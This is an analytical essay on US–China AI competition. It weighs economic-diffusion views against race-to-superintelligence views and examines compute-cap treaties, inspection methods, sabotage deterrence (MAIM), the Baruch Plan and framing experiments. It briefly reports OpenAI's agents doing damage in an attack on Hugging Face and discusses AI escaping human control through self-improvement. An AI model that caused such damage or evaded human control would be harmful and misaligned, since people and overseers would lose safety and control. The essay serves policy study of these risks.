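The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. Ding thinks a country's rise depends more on how quickly its whole economy adopts such a technology than on whether it dominates a new, fast-growing industry, the factor a common theory emphasizes. Fast adoption depends on a wide supply of ordinary engineers who can put the technology to work.

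One of Ding's cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. German firms dominated synthetic dyes, an advanced industry of the time, and German universities led in chemistry, but this was not enough to put Germany ahead. Ding attributes the American success to machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. The use of these tools spread from making guns to making sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and engineers agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws.

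Productivity figures fit this account. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry estimates that just before the First World War an American manufacturing worker produced about twice as much as a British one, while a German worker produced only about a fifth more. But America also had cheap resources, a huge home market and a shortage of skilled workers, which gave factory owners a reason to buy machines regardless of what the colleges taught. With only three industrial revolutions to compare, it is hard to say how much each cause contributed.

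In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argued that political leaders fixate on the wrong things in AI, and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. If he is right, neglecting its technical colleges would hurt the United States more than losing a few months at the frontier of AI.

### Interdependence and shared gains

Justin Sherman, then a fellow at the think tank New America, rejected the winner-takes-all view in a 2019 Nextgov article, *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'*. He pointed out that Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms, that American companies relied on Chinese manufacturing, and that researchers in the two countries wrote papers together. Broad restrictions could therefore cut American universities and businesses off from money and knowledge. He also argued that both countries can benefit from the same advance,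 such as a system that predicts cancer more accurately.

The argument from interdependence has weakened. The United States has since restricted chip exports and American investment in Chinese AI, and China's curbs on gallium and germanium showed that a government can use a rival's dependence against it. The argument about shared benefits has held up better. It never depended on the two countries being friends, and Sherman himself wanted sanctions on Chinese firms that steal American technology.

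### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the comparison with electricity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages, in which researchers invent new AI methods, companies develop products, and people and organisations slowly change how they work. A sudden advance in methods still has to pass through the later stages. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Similarly, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

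In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Companies in some industries may race to the bottom on safety, but regulators have stopped such races before, for example in meatpacking and aviation. They see no straightforward reason for a race between countries, because careless adoption mostly harms the country that allows it. They compare AI to nuclear power, which did not set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did.

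That comparison is weaker than the one with electricity. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, and an AI agent can cross borders even more easily. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to race.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments would strengthen defences against cyberattacks, screen orders for materials that could go into biological weapons, and require companies to report incidents. They reject what they call nonproliferation, which includes export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models has already spread too far. They also fear that if everyone relies on a few companies, a single flaw or stolen model could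 endanger everyone.

### How the argument fared in 2026

The economic evidence still supported this view in May 2026. Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable.

AI capabilities have improved quickly, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor now say they expect this to continue. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation that will study, among other things, whether AI can automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of social transformation. Their theory never depended on slow invention, so rapid progress in the laboratory does not refute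 it, but this also makes the theory hard to test until much later.

They have tried to test one part of it. In August, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* described an experiment in which AI agents took on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data, and they left more than half of one budget unspent.

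This shows only what one system could not do last summer and does not establish a lasting limit. MIT Technology Review identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.8, and companies have released stronger models since. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kapoor and his colleagues call the findings tentative and plan to repeat the test.

Critics dispute the theory on different grounds. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and then overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, objects that a technology isn't normal just because its effects are slow at first. The post accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway, but its reason, that the West must not slow its defences while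 its adversaries improve their attacks, is close to the arms-race frame.

Another critic accepted their economic account but thought that cyberattacks and biological weapons justified restrictions on what companies can release. Their reply in May, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that governments can improve resilience without such restrictions. It also discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. That reluctance is a serious weakness, because their plan depends on resilience.

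The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and that a badly behaved system would fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. OpenAI's agents did their damage before any customer had a chance to reject them. But Hugging Face used an open model in its defence, as advocates of resilience would have hoped.

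### What a delay costs

Suppose AI will eventually make a country 10 percent richer, adding half a percentage point a year for 20 years. If safety tests delay every new model by three months, the country will be about an eighth of a percentage point poorer at any given time than it would have been without them. If clumsy rules make hospitals and factories adopt AI a quarter more slowly, the country will have gained 7.5 percent after 20 years instead of 10, a loss 20 times as large as the one from testing.

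On these assumptions, a government can require testing and safety standards for new models without giving up much. If critics say this lets the rival win, the government can answer that a three-month delay helps the rival very little. A surprising Chinese model is not an emergency either, because Chinese businesses will need years to make full use of it. Officials should worry more about rules that burden users. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, warn against treating all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk, because some merely convert scanned documents into text. Good rules can also speed adoption, as a US law did in 2000 by making electronic signatures valid.

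A slowdown also has smaller downsides, but it seems less necessary. If society has decades to adapt, there is little reason to hold back research. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further study might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. They want more research into such risks but oppose restrictions that people can reasonably reject. Arms-control-style limits on computing power would also leave advanced AI in fewer hands, which they consider a danger in itself.

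Some of their proposals, including early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, make sense whichever side is right. The frame also leaves room for laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, because the argument does not extend to those laws, as a review in the online law journal Jotwell points out.

### When adoption becomes a race

Governments have taken up the idea that adoption matters, but many officials still talk about winning. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, identifies slow adoption as a bottleneck and calls for a "try-first" culture in industry. It also proposes to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, and warns that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that sends customers to rivals. David Sacks has called market share the measure of who is winning.

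China's AI Plus programme is even more explicit about speed. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines call for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In congressional testimony published by Brookings as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan likewise concluded that Beijing is not aiming for AGI.

China's choice may partly reflect what it can afford, since each country has good reason to prefer the contest it is better placed to win. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. He says America would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI.

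Measuring success by market share can turn shared growth into a race. If American and Chinese AI companies both double their foreign sales, both countries are richer. But if they are the only two suppliers, their market shares stay the same, so neither has gained by that measure. Shares always add up to 100 percent, so one side can gain only if another loses. Timing also matters more, because a country that builds its data centres around one supplier's chips may not switch for years. Rules then look like handicaps again, because a company could lose a contract by spending three months on a safety test.

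A race for customers is still less dangerous than a race to superintelligence, because the loser can compete for the next contract. But it rewards companies for releasing models as widely as possible, including open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. Ding's history also gives reason to doubt how much a country gains by winning customers abroad. Germany sold dyes to the world and still fell behind the United States, which used machine tools more widely at home.

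### Whether an early lead compounds

The economic frame would fail if self-improving AI turned a short lead into a lasting one, as believers in a race to superintelligence expect. A delay of a few months could then put a competitor at a lasting disadvantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI makes half of the research work 100 times as fast and the rest stays the same, research goes only about twice as fast. But if AI speeds up 90 percent of the work by the same factor, research goes about nine times as fast, and at 99 percent, about 50 times. The argument therefore depends on how much of the work AI cannot speed up, and the speed-up that Amodei reported in September suggests that this share may be shrinking.

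Faster research can also make the same lead matter more. Suppose a single number could measure capability, and two countries follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. If progress then levels off, the follower catches up six months later. The lead lasts only if the leader uses those six months to pull further ahead or to hold the follower back.

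Slow adoption would limit much of what the leader could do in that time. Even with a good design, a factory or missile takes time to build. A cyberattack takes far less time, because an attacker can run a new model as soon as it exists. The comparison with electricity is weakest for cyberattacks, which are also where a government would most fear being second.

Several kinds of evidence could help to tell whether leads compound:

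- **Open-ended research.** If experts regularly accept papers that AI agents produce without help, one important bottleneck has gone. Repeated failures by much stronger models would support Narayanan and Kapoor.
- **The pace of whole projects.** Faster coding proves little if experiments still take as long as before. Companies would have to show that they reach the next large advance sooner without a matching increase in computing power or staff.
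- **The gap between leaders and followers.** If leads compound, the gap in capability should widen as AI does more of the research. A stable or shrinking gap would count against compounding, unless the followers were copying or stealing the leader's work.
- **The depth of adoption.** Hours of use and output per worker show more than the number of people who have tried a chatbot. A sudden rise across many industries would suggest that organisations are adapting much faster than they did to electricity.

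The first three would give the earlier warning, because companies use new models for their own research before they sell them. But much of that evidence is inside the companies. A government that waited for the productivity statistics might not learn that leads compound until a rival was far ahead.

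## Enforcing limits by inspection or by threat

Two governments that each fear the other will gain a sudden and lasting lead can agree to limit AI development and let each other inspect for compliance. If they can't agree, each can threaten to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance. The two approaches overlap, because a treaty also needs some way to respond to a country that cheats.

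### What a limit has to specify

The 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests capped individual explosions at 150 kilotons, left each country to measure the other's tests from a distance, and allowed either to withdraw if its supreme interests were in danger. An AI treaty also has to specify what it limits, how to count it, who checks, and what happens after a breach.

An international agreement would ideally limit what AI systems can do. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. It therefore proposes limiting the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

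The rules for counting matter as much as the numerical limit. A developer could keep improving an existing model if there were no separate limit on further training, or spread one large project over several buildings if the rules didn't define a cluster.

### Why computing power is the usual object

The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier developers cannot do without it. Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that these data centres hold about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress.

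A cap on training, however, does not stop developers from getting better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues accept that if someone trains a dangerous model before a treaty takes effect, governments will also have to control how people use models, which would be much more invasive.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

A 150-kiloton explosion is as large today as it was in 1974, but the same amount of computing power produces a more capable AI system each year because researchers find more efficient methods. If efficiency doubles every year, a fixed cap on computing power allows the equivalent of eight times as much computing after three years (2 × 2 × 2), so regulators would have to cut the cap to an eighth of its original level to hold capability constant.

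Scher and colleagues cite a faster historical trend, in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft lets anyone keep up to 16 unmonitored Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. The last column shows how far that allowance would have to fall to give the same protection.

| Years after signing | Value of a fixed cap if efficiency doubles yearly | Value if it triples yearly | Unmonitored chips allowed if it triples |
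|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | About 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | About 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | Less than 1 |

At the start, 16 chips would need about two years to do the amount of training the draft forbids. Three years later, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than four weeks. Averages also hide sudden jumps. According to one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computation.

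They therefore want to restrict both computing power and research into more capable general AI. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because otherwise regulators would eventually have to monitor home computers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

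Ideas are much harder to police than chips. In the comments on the announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one person proposed restricting what researchers may publish and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and vice versa. Another replied that if someone then discovered an extremely efficient method, both governments would know it and each could use it in secret.

### Three designs for a treaty

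*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that drew on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Three later designs differ in what they would do with the time they gain:

- The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction.
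- Plan A is the deal at the centre of *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast.
- The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a global convention in a January 2026 note for Forethought, which he described as work in progress.

| | Draft agreement | Plan A | Global convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research toward superintelligence | Rapid self-improvement by AI, with a capability ceiling that both countries raise together | All frontier development, for one month |
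| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | Each country's auditors, and anyone who reads the public training logs | Left open |
| What follows a breach | Sanctions, then action to stop the project | Either side can destroy data centres built since the deal | Countries that do not pause cannot attend |
| How it ends | When superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps after decades | With superintelligence around 2040, or later if alignment is unsolved | After a month, unless extended |
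| Frame it relies on | Common security | Common security, without trust | Slowing down while keeping a lead |

The draft agreement is the strictest. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to declared sites. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). The upper limit is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so companies could not legally train another model that large. Scher and colleagues compare this to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the great powers to scrap dozens of warships. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them heavily.

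Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up America's technological lead. A president could defend this loss only on common-security grounds. They also acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

Plan A would let AI keep improving at a slower pace until the mid-2030s. Development would then stop at about the level of the best human experts, and those systems would be used to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Companies would have to publish how they train their models. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China would accept because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The tie also makes the plan difficult to sell in Washington. Its supporters respond by promising enormous growth for everyone, an argument closer to the frame of a long economic contest.

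They also see dangers in going too slowly. Arms-control deals seldom last forever. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Kokotajlo gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and thinks that even if it happened, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent.

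He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. One of his tentative ideas is to make companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research and training, which now take up perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent and also slow China, which imitates American advances. Such a rule would need much less checking than a treaty.

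MacAskill's convention would be the least burdensome option. A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, would decide when AI had begun to accelerate technological progress dramatically. The United States would promise in advance to pause for a month at that point and host talks on treaties covering AI, new weapons, resources in space and other problems. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, though the United States would probably make the final decisions.

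The pause would use up only one month of America's lead. But a month is long enough to negotiate only if much of the drafting is done beforehand, and it is too long if AI improves dramatically within days. The United States might also become so powerful soon afterwards that nobody could make it keep its promises. MacAskill replies that it might keep them anyway, or that the treaties could put an international project in charge of further development. The second answer is stronger, although it requires Washington to give up power when it has most to gain by keeping it.

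### What inspectors could check today

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides verification methods into those a country can use alone, those that require access to the other side's sites, and those that require agreements about chips or changes to them. The methods vary widely in how intrusive they are and how ready they are for use.

| Method | What it can show | State in 2025–26 | How intrusive |
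|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are | Usable now | Low |
| Visits to count chips | Whether a declared site matches its declaration | Usable now | Moderate |
| Location checks built into chips | Whether a chip has moved | Needs secure keys in the chips | Low once installed |
| Repeating a sample of the computation | Whether chips are running finished models or training new ones | Pilot systems | High unless privacy protections work |
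| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether people are doing secret research | Usable now, with uncertain results | High for researchers |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access to data centres. But counting chips is much easier than finding out what they are used for. One approach is to record the data that enters and leaves the machines, then rerun a small sample of the work on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match, the owner has probably described the work honestly.

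Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of this kind on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo, an engineering company, builds such systems and so has an interest in their success. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, sets out a broader design that still needs laboratory testing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment for Plan A should take one to two years to prepare. Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware cost at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 percent on the cost of each new data centre. Development time and access, more than money, are therefore the main obstacles at present.

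In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. He adds that no system can eliminate the need for trust, because each side must still rely on the original declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. He is right, but a treaty can survive some uncertainty if a small breach does little harm.

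It is uncertain how much harm a hidden project could do. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo argues that if such a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, companies with far more chips could do so in months without a treaty, making the present race even more dangerous. That is a good argument against the race, but it does not make the treaty safe, because the hidden project would keep going while the large projects held back under Plan A. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team disagreed about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

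Inspection also has political limits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds workable ways to verify some agreements even under pessimistic assumptions. But it identifies severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A treaty could probably cover a data centre more easily than the software in a drone.

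Inspectors who can read training code may also learn trade secrets or how close behind a rival is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's position can make a race more dangerous. The draft agreement addresses these risks by logging all access and forbidding inspectors to take data away. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their training methods. Nobody can then steal those methods, but America loses whatever advantage it had from keeping them secret.

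### Whether anyone would punish a breach

Inspection deters cheating only if countries expect consequences when they are caught. Those consequences matter especially under Plan A because countries would slow improvements in algorithms but keep building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world's computing power for AI would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, self-improvement that would have taken a year before the deal could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

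Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Either each country's new chips would stop working without regular codes from its rival, or each country would build its new data centres in third countries, where the rival could seize them. If the deal failed, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they had before it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz describes this as a version of the deterrence that other researchers propose without a treaty.

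Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. A country that punished another for cheating would lose its own data centres in return, so the fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would here discourage punishment.

Suppose China sees the United States break the deal. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own, which we can count as a loss of 10. If it does nothing, there is some chance of a disaster, which would be a loss of 40. At a 20 percent chance, the expected loss from doing nothing is 8, so China does better to let America continue. At 30 percent it is 12, so China does better to act. The threat is therefore credible only if China thinks the chance is above 25 percent, and it could quickly lose that credibility under a new leader who worries less about AI.

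The threat is weaker still for China because carrying it out could leave China further behind the United States. In the scenario for 2040, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but it would fall back to about a tenth as much if both countries lost their new data centres.

Kokotajlo replies that punishment ought to hurt the country imposing it too, since otherwise countries would threaten it over tariffs. He accepts that one side might call the other's bluff, but thinks several years of slower progress would still leave the world better off. Whether one agrees depends on how dangerous one thinks the present course is. A faster collapse adds little risk if AI is very likely to escape human control anyway, but if the danger is now modest, Plan A could make it much worse.

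Davidson leans toward the opposite approach, in which countries stop building data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. If the deal failed, there would then be no large stock of unused computing power. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but points out that governments can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. Better algorithms could also leak to hidden projects. Each approach lets one input to AI progress keep growing, and makes a sudden return to racing more dangerous in a different way.

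### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that rivals might restrain one another without a treaty. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* sets out their reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence either controls it and can threaten its rivals, or loses control and endangers everyone. Either way, its rivals have a reason to stop it. If they can credibly threaten to disable the project, the state may decide not to begin.

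They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM fits the arms-race frame more easily than a treaty does, because an official can support it without trusting the rival or giving up ordinary competition in AI. In the worked example, a credible threat lowers the payoff for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman cite the same danger of preventive attack to argue that states should not race at all.

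Critics, including researchers at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, object, among other things, that nobody has agreed where the red line is. AI improves in many small steps, and each may look too minor to justify an attack. A project to build a better commercial product may also look like a bid for dominance. Governments could wait too long, or attack a project that posed no threat.

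Sabotage might also fail. A rival would have to notice the danger in time, but the decisive advance might be an idea that a few researchers keep to themselves. Even a successful attack might only delay a developer that could repair the damage and resume work somewhere harder to reach.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. The target might retaliate, and a government that expected an attack might rush to finish its project first. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing course alone, and that the uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely.

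In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead into an unbeatable advantage. On this view, governments will be tempted to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone approves, and the task is to make that temptation less dangerous. Under the original proposal, governments would explain in advance how they would respond, keep data centres away from cities and let each other see more of what they are doing.

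It is plausible that states would be tempted to attack, but this does not show that fear of an attack would deter their rivals. States have often known that a rival might attack and gone ahead anyway. The stabilising measures are more persuasive, and could make mistaken attacks less likely and reduce deaths if an attack occurred. But several of them depend on agreement, because a government can only know that a rival has stayed behind a red line if both share a definition of the line and the government has some way to see inside the rival's data centres. Making MAIM more reliable therefore makes it more like a treaty with inspections.

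### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. A committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, had concluded that inspectors alone could not police rival national industries, because the same materials and plants could serve both power stations and bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any secret national plant would then be a breach, so inspectors would not have to judge what it was for.

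The draft agreement on AI uses similar reasoning. A large cluster of chips outside a declared site would break the rules whatever its owner was doing with it.

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that countries should be punished for violations and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working.

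Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The American order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had the bomb, and the Soviet order would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

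Moscow also refused to give up its veto and regarded intrusive inspection as interference and a cover for spying. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, which did not reassure Moscow. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

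A better sequence might not have saved the plan, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he may never have intended to stop. But the dispute over sequence gave each government a reasonable ground to refuse, so neither had to find out whether the other was sincere.

### Where AI is easier and where it is harder

Nobody has built superintelligence, so neither side would have to surrender a finished weapon first. The draft agreement sets the same 120-day deadline for both countries to declare and move their chips. Satellites can now find large data centres without anyone's permission, whereas in 1946 the United States could see little inside the Soviet Union.

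The draft also avoids Baruch's quarrel over the veto by giving Washington and Beijing one each. But a council of the two countries would have to approve surprise inspections by consensus, which seems to let either block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide whether to act alone. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could not easily sign a treaty with Beijing, but Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

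Other parts of the problem are harder than in 1946. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by half or two-thirds every year, unlike the amount of plutonium a bomb needs. A thief can copy an AI model without removing the original. Few people earned a living from atomic energy when Baruch spoke, but large companies now depend on AI chips and would lobby against any limit on them.

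The two countries could also disagree again about who should move first. The United States might insist on keeping its export controls until China opened its data centres to inspectors, as Amodei's call to negotiate while keeping those controls implies. China might refuse to admit inspectors until the United States lifted the controls, for fear of revealing its weaknesses to a rival that meant to stay ahead.

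Scher and colleagues try to avoid such a standoff by starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding stricter limits later. But if efficiency keeps tripling every year, a cap negotiated in stages over three years would have to be 27 times lower than one set today to give the same protection.

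## How frames affect public and official support

An agreement on AI needs domestic support as well as a willing rival, and people who propose a new frame usually hope it will help win that support. Psychologists and economists have tested part of this idea by changing only the name of a game.

### One game, two names

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had 48 Stanford students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. They called it the "Wall Street Game" for half the students and the "Community Game" for the rest. About a third of the players cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game. In a later review, *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) puts the difference at 34.6 percentage points.

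Dormitory advisers had picked out some students as likely to cooperate and others as likely to defect, but these reputations did not predict what the students did. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and predictions from their instructors, had much the same outcome. In both, the game's name mattered far more than the advisers and instructors had expected.

Later experiments have given mixed results. The largest two-player test in the review, by Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), had 448 participants and found a gap of 18.5 points, about half the original. *Playing a different game* (Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, 2020) reports two studies with 1,615 people in total. The name made a difference when players had to choose between cooperating and defecting, but not when they could choose how much to cooperate.

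The 2023 paper also reports a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich. Each member of a group of four received 20 points and could keep them or put them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Contributors got back only 0.4 points for each point they put in, so a selfish player would give nothing. Over ten rounds, players gave more when the game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game," but in a single round the name made no difference. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found higher contributions under the Wall Street name.

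It is also unclear whether "Wall Street" makes people more selfish or "Community" makes them more generous, because experimenters who compared a loaded name with a neutral one found no statistically significant effect. For AI, politicians might only have to stop talking about an arms race, or they might need a better frame to replace it. An economic frame does not necessarily make people more cooperative, either. In a 1974 study cited in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, people cooperated more in a game called "international negotiations" than in one called "economic bargaining."

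Researchers disagree about why a game's name matters. Ellingsen and colleagues found that the name had no effect when one player moved first and the other could see the move, which suggests that it mainly changes what people expect others to do. Columbus and colleagues found that the name changed how much players thought their interests conflicted. The arms-race frame could have both effects, since it describes the rival as certain to race and the rival's gains as losses for one's own side.

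If a new frame works by changing what states expect of each other, it would help most in an assurance game. In the worked example, a state holds back when it thinks its rival is more than 37.5 percent likely to hold back too. A frame that raised this estimate from 30 to 45 percent would change the state's choice, but the same increase would not change its choice in a prisoner's dilemma. The frame should also matter less once each state can see what the other is doing.

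These experiments are weak evidence about governments. Students hear one name for the game from one experimenter and play for a few dollars, while governments hear many descriptions, often from people who want something from them, and have months to study the stakes.

### Each side's picture of the other

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), Scott Plous, then a psychologist at Stanford, surveyed U.S. senators about the nuclear arms race. He wanted to know how American and Soviet leaders ranked the possible combinations of arming and disarming, and how each side thought the other ranked them. He could not survey the Soviet leadership, so he used people who could stand in for it, and he also reviewed political declarations from both countries.

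Plous concluded that the arms race looked less like a prisoner's dilemma than a "perceptual dilemma," in which both sides preferred mutual disarmament but each thought the other wanted an advantage. Both governments would then arm because they misread each other's intentions.

Plous (1987), in a second article with the same title, reported an experiment on how to escape competition. Some participants faced an opponent who stuck to the status quo, and competition continued. Others faced an opponent who took steps towards disarmament, and they cooperated significantly more in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. One would expect this, because participants wanted mutual disarmament most only in the perceptual dilemma.

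The survey is an imperfect measure of what leaders wanted. Senators had nothing to lose by telling a psychologist that mutual disarmament would be best, and the stand-ins for Soviet leaders may have been more peaceable, or more diplomatic, than the leaders themselves. Stated preferences also leave out the fear of cheating. A senator could sincerely want both countries to disarm and still vote for new missiles because nobody could verify a deal.

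The same survey would be useful for AI. If American and Chinese officials both preferred a mutual slowdown, but each group thought the other wanted to win, publishing the answers might help. If either group preferred to race while the other slowed down, a friendlier frame would not solve the problem.

### Messages about an AI arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested descriptions of AI rivalry in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a University of Oxford report. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and randomly divided them into four groups. One group read no message, and the other three each read one of the following: a nationalist case for American leadership, a warning about the risks of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity.

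Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. The messages did little to change agreement with either statement. But only the group that had read about the risks of an arms race agreed significantly more with cooperation than with military investment. The other groups tended to support both about equally.

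Many people evidently did not see the two policies as alternatives. This helps advocates of managed competition, who want both, but advocates of a slowdown have to persuade the public to choose between them. The experiment predates ChatGPT, however, and people who now use AI every week may respond differently.

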